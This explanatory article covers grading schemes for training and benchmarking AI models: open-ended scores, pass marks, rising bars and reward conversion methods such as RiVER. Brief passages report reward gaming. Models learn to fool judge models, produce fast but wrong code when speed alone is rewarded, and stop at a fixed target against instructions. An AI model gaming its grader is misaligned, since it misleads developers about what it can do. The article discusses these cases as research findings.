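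AlgoTune is a less convincing success for open-ended scoring than its extra tier suggests. In each of its 154 tasks, a model writes a faster version of a standard routine, such as one for compressing files. According to Epoch AI, the official score is also a harmonic mean of speedups. Dong and colleagues set the pass mark at 1.1 times the speed of the reference program, and most runs exceeded it. Yet on their version of the saturation index used by Akhtar and colleagues, the open-ended score was almost as saturated as the pass mark, at 0.58 against 0.63. An open-ended score therefore does not always help much, even when most runs exceed the pass mark.

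Many benchmarks, like most of the Terminal-Bench tasks, have no quantity suitable for an open-ended score. Dong and colleagues found none in their sample from SWE-bench Verified, which also has a problem that an open-ended score would not solve. Of the median agent's passing solutions, 17.7% fail stricter tests. This share varies between agents by about two percentage points, while neighbours in the ranking are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

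On tasks without a measure of quality, agents may still differ in efficiency. Six agents had statistically tied pass rates on Terminal-Bench, but their typical token use differed by a factor of 7.3. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for continuing to use CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. On the corrected version of the benchmark, the best agent solved all 39 tasks and the next four solved 38, but agents with similar accuracy still differed in efficiency and reliability.

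Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost separately from quality. When they combined the two into one score on ALE-Bench, the ranking of the later models was negatively correlated with the human contest ratings, because the score mostly rewarded low cost.

### Keeping the reference solutions fixed

Open-ended scores are comparable over time only if the starting and reference solutions stay the same. Replacing the 25-second reference in the example with a 12.5-second one lowers the three log-ratio scores from 0.5, 1.03 and 1.5 to 0.33, 0.69 and 1, although the programs are unchanged. If only some tasks get faster references, those tasks also have less weight in the average, which can change the ranking of the models.

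*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in the development of a language model. Its developers scaled each benchmark result against a lower and an upper reference score, allowed results to fall outside that range, and raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared. They warn that averages are directly comparable only if they use the same set of references.

Dong and colleagues therefore recommend freezing both solutions and recording the date. The benchmark's maintainers can then publish a new version with a stronger reference without changing the meaning of the old scores. With the log-ratio, anyone who has the old and new references can convert an old score to the new scale, unless that score had reached one of the limits. In the example, the conversion multiplies every score by two-thirds. Grades based on a pass mark can't be converted this way, because they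 don't record how far each program was from the mark.

The same program runs faster on a newer computer, so Dong and colleagues keep the starting and reference programs, rather than just their recorded times, and time them again on the machine that runs the new attempts. To link different sets of tasks, they suggest running a few old agents on the new tasks. They tested this on an older half and a harder, newer half of ALE-Bench, and the accuracy from re-running three agents was within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy from re-running every old model.

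## Ways to make the bar rise as models improve

A frozen reference keeps scores comparable over the years, but training doesn't require comparable scores. An update depends only on how attempts compare with each other or with a current standard, which can rise as the model improves. That standard can be the average of the model's own attempts, the best result anyone has found, an opponent of equal strength, or a list of written criteria that changes during training.

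### The average of the model's own attempts

With an open-ended score, GRPO already has a rising bar, because the group's average rises with the model.

Suppose four routing programs produce plans that average 940, 960, 980 and 1,000 km. The bar is the group's average, 970 km, so the 960 km program gets a positive advantage. Later in training, four new programs average 840, 860, 880 and 900 km. The bar is now 870 km, without anyone having reset it, and the 880 km program gets a negative advantage even though it would have been the best in the earlier group. A pass/fail task also uses the group's average score, but where a pass scores 1, that average can't rise above 1.

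A developer who prefers a pass mark can keep resetting it to the median of the model's recent results. About half of the attempts then pass, whatever the model's ability, and pass/fail updates are largest at that pass rate. But the grades still don't show any differences among the programs that pass.

The drawback is that advantages don't measure absolute progress. If the grader scores distance directly, the two groups of routing programs get the same four advantages, even though the later programs save another 100 km. The advantages would also be the same if the model had got worse and produced the groups in the opposite order. The developer can easily fix this for the routing task by also plotting the average distance, but it is harder when the only available grade is relative.

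Comparing attempts with the average also favours consistency. Suppose one approach always gives 860 km, while another gives 900 km nine times out of ten and 800 km the rest of the time. The first has the better average and is better for a delivery company that runs the model once a day, but the second is better for someone who can run the model a hundred times and keep only the best program.

### The best result so far

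In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, each record becomes the time to beat. Contestants write code to train a language model with 124 million parameters as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to 3.28. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) turned the speedrun into a task for AI systems, with the loss target as a validity check and the training time as an open-ended score.

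Contestants have kept breaking the NanoGPT speedrun record. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time fell from 45 minutes to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July, then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). On average, each record cut the time by about 4%. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes the dozens of failed experiments that preceded a 0.6-second improvement in May, which brought the time to 81.2 seconds.

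Beating the record required more original ideas over time. METR classified every record and found that contestants invented only one of the ideas behind the first 20 records, but a third of those behind the later ones. Most early records applied or adapted existing techniques. A model trained against the current record would therefore increasingly have to do original research as well as reach a higher score.

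AI systems have beaten the record too. Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write about 900 versions of the leading code from August 2025, and the best one cut the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds. METR counted 77 records, four of them credited to an AI agent alongside a person. But the history includes only successes, so we can't tell from it how often an agent would beat the record if it tried.

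In training, a pass mark set at the current record would soon produce almost no passes unless the model kept improving. Suppose a model makes independent attempts without improving, and no two results are equal. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of the next 16 beats the record is 16 in 1,016, or 1.6%. After 10,000 attempts, it is 0.16%. These figures hold for any task, because each attempt is equally likely to be the best. If other people are also setting records, the chance is lower still.

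The speedrun record can be too far ahead for a model to improve on. METR (2026) started agents from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the starting code when METR re-tested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, tested 18 models on another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Each model started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and its score was the share of the gap to the human record of 2,600 that it closed. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap by reaching 2,726 steps, Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and Kimi K2.7 closed 7.2%. The best runs also lasted longer, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared all the models on equal budgets. No model reached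 2,600 steps, so a pass mark at the record would have given all 18 the same failing grade.

If a task has a long history of records and the latest one is out of reach, the developer can start the model from an older record and measure how much it improves on that. The older the record, though, the more likely the model has already read about the later improvements.

A record can also be partly luck. The same training code gives a slightly different loss each time, so someone who tries enough variants will eventually find one that passes by chance. Prime Intellect therefore required an average loss below 3.27859 over eight runs, instead of 3.28, so the chance of passing by luck alone is roughly one in a thousand. Without such a margin, a lucky result becomes the next target, and a better program may fail to beat it.

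Agents can also treat a moving target as a fixed one. In an earlier speedrun experiment, Prime Intellect had to remind its agents to keep improving on each new record instead of stopping once they had beaten 3,500 steps, even though their guidelines had included this instruction from the start.

### Training a model to set one record

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single problem while it was trying to solve it. They define a discovery as any result better than the best one known. Only the best solution matters, so the model's average attempt can be poor, and the model can get worse at everything else.

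Ordinary training doesn't suit this goal. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 may require a breakthrough, but a reward based on speed would be only about 5% higher. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore replaced the average reward with an objective that favours the best attempts. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on their method, writes it as

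objective = (1/β) × log(average of e^(β × reward))

When β is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As β grows, it approaches the highest reward. An attempt's advantage, before a penalty for drifting from the original model, is

advantage = e^(β × reward) / (average of e^(β × reward)) − 1

The method chooses β separately for each group, so that the weights are as uneven, by a standard measure, as they would be if half of the attempts counted equally and the rest were ignored. For eight attempts with evenly spaced scores, the formula gives the best attempt an advantage of about +2.9, the second +1.0, the third almost 0, and the other five between −0.5 and −1. GRPO would give the top four +1.5, +1.1, +0.7 and +0.2. In practice, the method compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, which favours the best one even more.

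Because β adjusts to the spread of the scores, a tiny improvement late in the search can have as much influence as a large one at the start. So the measurements have to be accurate, or the largest updates will go to lucky attempts.

The other change is that new attempts start from earlier solutions. To choose one, the software scores each solution by adding the best result that has come from it so far to a bonus, which is larger for high-ranking solutions and for those it has rarely tried. The starting points therefore get better during the search, but solutions that looked less promising still have some chance of being chosen.

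Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each run made 50 updates with 512 attempts each and cost about $500. They tested the parts of the method on a contest to write fast code for an AI chip, where the best human program took 1,371 microseconds:

| Version | Fastest program (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Simpler rule for choosing earlier solutions | 1,329 |
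| β fixed at 2 | 1,484 |
| Average reward, with earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| No training, with earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Full objective, without earlier solutions | 5,274 |
| No training, without earlier solutions | 5,352 |

Letting the model start from earlier solutions helped by far the most. Once it could do that, training on the average reward added little, but training on the new objective was enough to beat the human record. These results come from a single task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

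The full method set new records on six of nine problems. It lowered the best known upper bound in a problem that Erdős posed in 1955 from 0.380924 to 0.380876, although the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model also beat the old bound, with 0.380906. In the AtCoder contest about mackerel and sardines, it scored 567,062, which was 65 points more than the human winner, but the agents described in the previous section later beat that score. Of the other three problems, it matched the best known result for packing circles, fell short of the best known result for an inequality, and did not beat the best human program in a second chip contest.

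The method only works with continuous rewards, so it cannot yet help with problems that are simply solved or unsolved. It is a way of finding good solutions, and the experiments don't show whether the trained models improved at anything else. A developer who wants a generally better model might start from strong earlier solutions too, but should be more careful with an objective that rewards rare successes and gives little weight to other attempts.

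### An opponent of equal strength

Self-play in games can raise the bar without any measured quantity. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. Its opponent improved whenever it did. Each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which is almost as crude as a pass/fail grade, but the program always has an opponent that it beats only some of the time.

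Even this bar can stop working. Strong chess players draw many of their games, and if every game ended in a draw, the results would no longer separate good play from bad. Successive versions of a program can also form a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Playing each new version against a collection of older ones helps detect this.

Self-play scores don't measure absolute strength, because a program that plays itself scores 50% whether it is weak or strong. DeepMind measured AlphaZero's progress with matches against other programs, including Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time.

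Written answers can compete in a similar way if a judge, usually a language model, picks the better of two. Suppose a model writes eight plans for the same trip and the judge compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons. Each plan's score is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. The average score is always 50%, so the plans can't all get full marks, however good they are.

But the scores will differ even if the plans are equally good. If the judge has to pick a winner and effectively chooses at random, a typical plan will win about 1.3 contests more or fewer than the average of 3.5. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so these random differences would lead to full-sized updates. Letting the judge declare ties would help if it can recognise them.

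A plan's score also depends on which other plans it meets. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this as the typical risk of pairwise comparison. A plan that wins all seven contests in a weak group might lose all seven in a strong one. Comparing every pair also takes 28 comparisons for a group of 8 and 120 for a group of 16. A knockout tournament with 16 plans needs only 15, but it gives a much rougher ranking.

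### Criteria that change as answers improve

Another option for written work is to grade each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria like the requirements for the web applications described earlier. A model can reach the maximum score on a fixed rubric, and it may also learn to satisfy the criteria in ways nobody wanted. The rubric can instead change during training.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, did this for a model with eight billion parameters that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Each question has its own rubric, which develops as follows:

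1. Before training, the software searches the web for the question, and a language model writes some initial criteria based on what the search finds. These stay in the rubric throughout.
2. During training, the model in training writes several answers. The rubric-writing model reads them alongside the current criteria and proposes new ones. Some reward strengths that the rubric missed, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate.
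3. A judge model gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The answer's score is the weighted total, divided by the sum of the positive weights.
4. The software deletes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same score. It ranks the rest by how widely the scores vary and keeps only those at the top.

The last step replaces criteria that no longer separate the answers, much as dynamic sampling does with tasks. For example, once every answer cites a recent clinical trial, a criterion that requires one can be replaced with a harder one.

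The gain from changing the rubrics was modest. Without the added criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, although the gap widened as training went on. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so fixed rubrics could probably have produced most of the improvement. The quality of the initial criteria also mattered. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, the model's average rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on a web search, to 55.6 with criteria written without searching, and to 54.8 with a single general rubric.

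Li and colleagues argue that changing the criteria is not enough, because the way a judge turns them into a score can also fail. For example, if an answer contains invented statistics, adding a criterion about evidence may lower its overall score only slightly, while a separate penalty for invented facts could lower it a lot. Their system, EvoRS, can change the criteria, the scoring method and the way it combines several scores.

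Every five updates, an AI agent looks for weaknesses in how the current grading system has graded recent answers. If it finds one, it proposes several changes. The software then applies the current system and each proposal to the same set of answers. It adopts a change only if it fixes the weakness without spoiling the grades of sound answers or losing the distinctions between answers to the same question.

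Li and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on writing and roleplay, then had three stronger models judge the results on fixed benchmarks:

| Training | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric per kind of task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| A fixed rubric for each question | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| DR Tulu's changing rubrics | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Rubrics based on pairwise comparisons | 56.4 | 58.6 |
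| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

EvoRS beat the best fixed rubric by only about half a point in writing, but by 5.7 points in roleplay, where every other method left the model worse than before training. DR Tulu's method did no better than fixed rubrics here. It was designed for research questions, where a web search can supply facts to check, and searching may be less useful for fiction.

In another test, Li and colleagues used the grading system that EvoRS had reached by the end of training, unchanged, from the start of a new run. The scores fell to 56.3 in writing and 60.6 in roleplay, so the gain didn't come simply from ending up with a better rubric. Criteria suited to a late stage may be a poor guide early in training, much as a pass mark at the contest winner's level failed to separate weaker models. Another possible explanation is that EvoRS corrected one particular model's mistakes as they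 appeared, and the new run produced different mistakes.

A changing rubric can drift away from what people wanted. DR Tulu's software keeps the added criteria on which the current answers' scores differ most, but these aren't necessarily the most important ones. If the model always gave the correct dose of a medicine, for example, the software would drop an added criterion about the dose but might keep one about the number of subheadings. If the model later started to get doses wrong, the rubric wouldn't penalise the errors until the rubric-writing model added a new criterion for them. The permanent criteria in DR Tulu offer some protection, as does the check on sound answers in EvoRS. Both still rely on language models to decide what counts as good, and a model in training can learn to fool such judges.

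### A frozen scale for measuring progress

The usual remedy is to move the bar during training but measure progress on a fixed scale. Shao and colleagues changed their rubrics throughout training but tested the model on benchmarks with fixed criteria that people had written or checked. They found that a higher training reward did not always mean a higher benchmark score, so without the fixed tests they could have chosen the wrong version of the model.

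The speedrun task can serve both purposes. Contestants try to beat the latest record, while Prime Intellect measured every model's progress from the same baseline toward the same record, using a checking program that the models couldn't edit. OpenRSI, which is building much larger AI research tasks, also uses fixed checks and scores agents against the human method they started from.

For the routing task, a developer could keep some lists of addresses out of training. After every hundred updates, the current model would write a few programs, and the grader would run them on those lists. If the average distance keeps falling, the model is still improving, even though its average advantage in training is always zero. If the distance stops falling while training continues to reward some attempts over others, those rewards may reflect noise or tricks that work only on the training lists.

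A frozen test can also use graders that would be too expensive for training. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates and an expert marks 50 answers after every 100. At ten minutes per answer, the marking takes about 83 hours, which is affordable for a large run. The developer could also use these marks to check whether people still prefer the answers that a changing rubric rewards.

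## Turning open-ended scores into training updates

With open-ended scores, more groups of attempts produce a training signal. But GRPO treats a measurement error the same as a real difference in quality, and the size of a raw score can depend more on the test case than on the attempt. Developers therefore have to convert scores before training on them, and in some experiments a well-placed pass mark worked better than a finer score.

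### Score levels and wasted groups

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, extend the formula for the chance of a uniform group, p^G + (1 − p)^G, to any number of possible grades. If an attempt gets the lowest grade with probability p₁, the next with probability p₂ and so on, the chance is

p₁^G + p₂^G + p₃^G + …

For a task with a 95% pass rate and groups of 16, 44% of groups are uniform under pass/fail grading. If the grader instead sorts the passing programs into four speed bands, and the model is equally likely to reach each one, every band has a probability of 23.75%. The chance of a uniform group then falls to 4 × 0.2375^16 + 0.05^16, or about 4 in 10 billion. Even two equally likely bands would reduce it to about 1 in 75,000.

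How evenly the attempts spread across the bands matters more than the number of bands. If 90% of attempts land in one band and 5% in another, all attempts land in the same band in 19% of groups, and adding a hundred bands that the model never reaches would not change that figure.

Finer grades can also help when most attempts fail. *What Broke & Why* points out that wrong attempts can be wrong by different amounts. For example, if a question has several correct items, a grader can reward an answer for each one it includes.

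### How much partial credit can help

In *NeutronGym*, Ding and Do (2026) tested this by training an eight-billion-parameter model to design simulated neutron instruments, which steer neutron beams onto a sample. In the main task, the model had to match, to within 5%, both the width and the angular spread of a beam from a hidden design. A physics simulator graded the designs.

A design earned 0.25 for each of three validity checks it passed, which covered its settings, whether the simulation ran and whether enough neutrons arrived. The reward also rose with accuracy, even for designs outside the 5% limit, until the error fell to 2.5%. After training, the model solved 76.7% of 300 new instances, up from 11.3%. When Ding and Do instead rewarded only designs that met the 5% limit, the trained model solved 16.7%.

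The number of useful groups, meaning those whose rewards varied, explains the difference. With partial credit, five to seven of the eight groups in an update were typically useful. With pass/fail rewards, the median was 0.33.

Ding and Do ran the pass/fail version only once. They ran the partial-credit version twice, and the second run reached 69.0%, so the gap between the two versions is much larger than the variation between the partial-credit runs. Pass/fail grading removed the credit for validity and accuracy at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

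Partial credit also didn't guarantee success. When Ding and Do trained one model on three kinds of instrument at once, it solved 55.0% of instances of one kind, but a repeat with a different random seed solved only 2.3%. Training for longer could hurt too. On another set of instances, the success rate fell from 73.0% after 220 updates to 56.7% after 340, while the training reward kept rising.

Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, offer a useful way to think about continuous rewards. They trained models to write programs that solve the equations of heat flow, waves and fluids. Nobody knows exactly how large an error such a program should be allowed, so they treat the limit as random and reward each program with its chance of passing. If the limit follows an exponential distribution with average T, this gives

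reward = e^(−error / T)

With T at 0.1, errors of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 give rewards of 0.90, 0.37 and 0.007. The reward acts like the average of many pass marks, so it can distinguish between good programs as well as between mediocre ones. But it is almost flat for very large errors, so T has to suit the model's current ability.

Adding accuracy rewards raised performance by 8 to 13 percentage points over a baseline that rewarded any program for running and returning output in the right form. The baseline ignored accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether a continuous reward works better than a pass mark for accuracy.

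### When the differences are only noise

Suppose eight programs for the purchases task are correct and equally fast, but the grader records 0.499 seconds for one and 0.500 for the others. With a pass mark of one second, all eight pass and the update skips them. With an open-ended score, GRPO gives the supposedly faster program an advantage of +2.47 and the others −0.35 each.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that these are the same advantages as for one pass and seven failures. The size of the lead cancels out when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a lead of a thousandth of a second counts as much as one of ten seconds. With an open-ended score, a group that would otherwise have produced no update can therefore produce a misleading one.

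*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as the attempt's true quality plus noise. Dividing by the spread does little harm when the attempts differ a lot in quality, but it mostly magnifies the noise when they are nearly equal. In the paper's experiments, leaving out the division improved results with fine-grained, noisy rewards but made little difference with pass/fail rewards in mathematics. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples the minimum expected squared error of the update.

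One remedy is Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick explain that it still subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Chambon and colleagues used it in their speed experiments because they didn't want a group with one timing fluctuation to count as much as a group with several real optimizations. In the example, the lead of 0.001 seconds would produce a tiny update. But without the division, the units matter again, and a task scored in kilometres could outweigh one scored in seconds.

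Averaging several timings of each program also reduces noise, but if the programs are equally good, the remaining differences are still noise, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them back up to full size. A developer can instead treat differences smaller than the measurement error as ties, so that most groups of equally good programs produce no update.

Accurate timing takes dedicated hardware. For *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserved 128 graphics chips for checking and timing programs, and ran each program repeatedly after a warm-up. Chambon and colleagues also found that larger training batches led to a relative increase of up to 60% in the share of programs that were both correct and faster than 70% of human solutions.

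Pass/fail grades can be noisy too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that one Claude model scored 6 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no resource limits than with strict ones. Under the strict limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, for example when a brief jump in memory use made the system stop a program. If training attempts failed this way independently and at the same rate, 62% of groups of 16 would contain at least one such failure. Allowing three times the specified resources cut the error rate to 2.1% without significantly changing the score.

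### Why accurate raw scores can still mislead

Lin and colleagues identify two more problems, which arise even when every measurement is exact.

They call one of them scale dominance. Suppose two routing programs plan deliveries for two small towns and one whole country:

| Test case | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Small town 1 | 40 km | 50 km |
| Small town 2 | 50 km | 60 km |
| Whole country | 10,100 km | 10,000 km |
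| Average | 3,397 km | 3,370 km |

Program A is far better in both towns and only 1% worse for the country, but program B has the better average because the country's numbers are much larger.

The other problem, frequency dominance, arises because the effects of similar attempts add up. Suppose a group of 16 contains one excellent program that scores 100, ten versions of a familiar mediocre program that score 80 each, and five poor programs that score 20 each. The average is 62.5, so the excellent program is 37.5 points above average and each mediocre one is 17.5 points above. The ten mediocre programs' margins add up to 175 points, so the update reinforces the familiar approach almost five times as strongly as the better one.

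### How RiVER converts scores

Lin and colleagues' method, RiVER, ranks the attempts separately on each test case and gives the winner extra credit. In a group of G attempts, the reward on one test case is:

- 1 for an attempt that wins outright
- −1 for an attempt with invalid output
- (G − 1 − rank) / (G − 3), limited to between 0 and 1, minus 0.5, for every other attempt

When all five attempts are valid, the rewards from best to worst are 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. If one of the five is invalid, it gets −1.

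Tied attempts each get the average of their ranks. If two attempts tie for first place, each has a rank of 1.5 and gets a reward of 0.5, so neither receives the winner's bonus. If all five tie, each has a rank of 3 and gets a reward of 0. RiVER averages an attempt's rewards over all the test cases and uses the result as its advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation.

This removes scale dominance because a win in a small town counts as much as a win on the national list. The earlier log-ratio score would also favour program A, but it needs starting and reference solutions, while RiVER only compares the model's attempts with each other.

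RiVER reduces frequency dominance but doesn't eliminate it. In the group of 16, the excellent program gets 1 and the ten mediocre programs get about 0.15 each. The familiar approach still gets about 1.5 times as much total reinforcement as the excellent one, down from 4.7 times.

Ranking ignores the size of each lead, so beating the next program by 0.1% earns the same reward as beating it by 50%. This makes rewards sensitive to noise, because a tiny timing error can change the order. Noise was less of a concern for Lin and colleagues, whose graders calculated the quality of each solution instead of timing the program. Averaging over test cases also reduces the noise. If equally good programs finished in a random order on each of ten independent test cases, the spread of their average rewards would be about a third of the spread on a single test case.

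### What RiVER achieved

Lin and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, which have eight and nine billion parameters. They used 12 AtCoder contests of the same kind as those in ALE-Bench, but all more recent. For each contest, the model wrote 16 programs, each in a single response without feedback, and the grader ran them on ten hidden test cases.

The researchers compared RiVER with five other ways of using the same scores: the raw average, the raw average with a formula that favours the best attempts, a reward of 1 for the best attempt and 0 for the rest, scores standardized within each test case, and evenly spaced ranks. They then tested the models on ALE-Bench and on three sets of programming problems that have exact answers: two versions of LiveCodeBench and a set from the USA Computing Olympiad.

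| Reward | Qwen3: contest rating | Qwen3: exact-answer average | GLM: contest rating | GLM: exact-answer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 845 | 48.6% | 805 | 42.8% |
| Raw average | 903 | 48.7% | 886 | 44.7% |
| Raw average, favouring the best | 904 | 48.8% | 916 | 44.2% |
| 1 for the best, 0 for the rest | 926 | 48.4% | 915 | 45.0% |
| Standardized within test cases | 935 | 48.2% | 929 | 44.7% |
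| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | 48.5% | 931 | 43.9% |
| RiVER | 987 | 51.0% | 962 | 46.2% |

RiVER raised the two models' contest ratings by 142 and 157 points, the most of any method. Their ratings would still put both models in the bottom quarter of human participants.

RiVER also raised the averages on exact-answer problems, by 2.4 and 3.5 percentage points. This result is more interesting because the training tasks had no known answers. Training on raw scores brought no consistent gain for Qwen3, the stronger of the two models. Every method helped GLM somewhat, so RiVER's average there was only about 1.5 points higher than the average from training on raw scores.

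The winner's bonus seems to matter a surprising amount. Training with evenly spaced ranks uses the same comparisons as RiVER, but it left Qwen3's exact-answer average unchanged. Lin and colleagues averaged their results over three runs but gave no margins of error, so differences of one or two points may not be reliable.

They also examined the models' programs for one contest, which asks for 300 moving points to be joined into ten groups of 30 with the smallest possible penalty. Before training, Qwen3's best program grouped the points by their order in the list and largely ignored their positions. After training with RiVER, its program built each group by repeatedly adding the point nearest to any existing member. After training on raw scores, its program added the points nearest to a fixed starting point, which produced less compact groups. Both methods improve on the original, though both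 are simple.

The study covers two small models and one kind of work. Lin and colleagues also didn't give the same models an equal amount of training on pass/fail programming problems, which is the comparison that matters most to a developer choosing training tasks. That training might have raised the exact-answer scores by more than 2.4 and 3.5 points.

### Transfer compared with pass/fail training

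Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, partly fill this gap. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of optimization problem, such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. One version earned rewards according to how its solution compared with that of a standard algorithm. Another earned the same reward for any valid solution. They also trained a version on a set of pass/fail mathematics problems, and one on both mathematics and optimization. The quality column shows the average quality relative to the standard algorithm, with invalid answers counted as zero:

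| Training | Valid solutions | Quality | Average on five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 14.6% | 50.4 |
| Optimization, reward for validity | 86.6% | 17.8% | 51.1 |
| Optimization, reward for quality | 93.1% | 46.6% | 53.6 |
| Mathematics, pass/fail | not reported | not reported | 53.9 |
| Both, with reward for quality | 91.3% | 51.3% | 54.2 |

The five other tests cover logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. After training on the same optimization problems, rewarding quality led to an average score on these tests 2.5 points higher than rewarding validity did. More than half of that gap came from the science test. Validity is also an easy pass mark, and Li and colleagues note that models can meet it early in training. A fairer comparison would use a pass mark that required good solutions.

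Optimization training transferred about as well as mathematics training, and combining the two worked slightly better than either alone. So open-ended tasks can teach general skills, but these results don't suggest that they teach them better than pass/fail problems do.

### Experiments in which pass marks did better

Chambon and colleagues made a more direct comparison, with programming problems, timing equipment and number of updates held constant. The redesigned reward behind their best result was a pass mark. A program earned the full reward only if it was correct and ranked in the fastest 30% by comparison with human solutions. They also tried grades with several speed levels and continuous grades based on the same ranking:

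| Reward | Correct | Correct and faster than half of human solutions | Correct and faster than 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Pass mark at the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Several speed levels, best version | 45.6% | 30.1% | 18.6% |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 if correct | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Continuous, 0.33 to 1 if correct | 47.1% | 21.9% | 10.7% |
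| Continuous, 0.5 to 1 if correct | 46.4% | 21.4% | 10.4% |

The difference between the pass mark and the speed levels was small enough to be due to chance, but the continuous scores were clearly worse. A 32-billion-parameter model also did slightly better with the pass mark than with the speed levels.

Chambon and colleagues suspect that coarser grades filter out timing noise. Another possible reason is that the continuous scores gave speed too little weight. A wrong program got −1, so even in the first continuous version, the gap between a wrong program and the slowest correct one was as large as the whole range for speed. Under the pass mark, a slow correct program got the same grade as a wrong one. The continuous scores did worse as the range for speed narrowed, which fits this explanation.

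The result depended on where the pass mark was set. Setting it at the fastest 80% instead of the fastest 30% lowered the second figure from 31.3% to 22.9%, below the best continuous score. A pass mark could also make saturated tasks useful for training again. The 32-billion-parameter model often solved a problem correctly in every attempt, and requiring speed as well meant that some of these groups of attempts again included both passes and failures. The share of training batches with no differences in reward fell by about a tenth.

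The grader must require correctness, however it measures speed. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded speed alone, the models stopped producing any correct programs. They then gave separate rewards for speed and correctness, and in the version with a pass mark for speed, the share of correct programs fell to 35.8% because fast but wrong programs still received some reward.

Models trained with the pass mark for speed also did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, where the tests are too short to reward speed. They solved 40.6% and 53.9% of the problems, compared with 44.2% and 56.4% for the same models trained on correctness alone. With a few hundred test problems, drops of this size are only weak evidence of harm, but the results show no sign of the transfer that Lin and colleagues found. However, Lin and colleagues compared their models with untrained ones, while Chambon and colleagues compared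 theirs with models that had received the same number of updates on correctness.

Dai and colleagues also got better results with a few reward levels than with a continuous score. They trained a 230-billion-parameter model to write fast programs for graphics chips. A wrong program got a reward of −1 and a correct one got 1. The reward rose to 2 if the program was more than 5% faster than the standard version, and to 3 if it also beat an automatic optimizer by more than 5%. After training, the model beat the optimizer on 96.8% of 250 test tasks, compared with 60.4% when the reward was the speedup over the optimizer.

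A raw speedup makes a poor continuous score, though, because easy tasks and outliers influence it too much. *DRTriton* (2026) compared several reward formulas on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that also wrote programs for graphics chips. With a logarithmic reward, 18.6% of its programs beat the standard version, compared with 3.1% when the reward was proportional to the speedup.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026) uses the square of the logarithm and caps it:

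speed reward = 0.375 × (log₂ speedup)², up to a maximum of 1.5

A program that is twice as fast as the reference earns 0.375, and the reward reaches its maximum at four times the reference speed. A program that seems 5% faster only because of a timing error earns 0.002. The formula keeps the reward for such errors small, but this benefit disappears if all the attempts are otherwise equal and training divides by the standard deviation of their rewards.

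These experiments show that a model can learn less from a finer score than from a coarse one if the finer score is noisy, badly scaled or given too little weight. None of them compared a demanding pass mark with RiVER's method of ranking attempts within a group.

### The cost of long attempts

Many deep tasks take hours. If each attempt takes 12 hours, a group of 16 attempts takes 192 hours of work and produces only 16 grades for the training update.

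With an open-ended score, those hours are more likely to produce a useful update. With pass/fail grades, getting a group with both passes and failures takes 343 hours on average at a 95% pass rate and about 695 hours at 2%. A finer score can reduce that to 192 hours at best.

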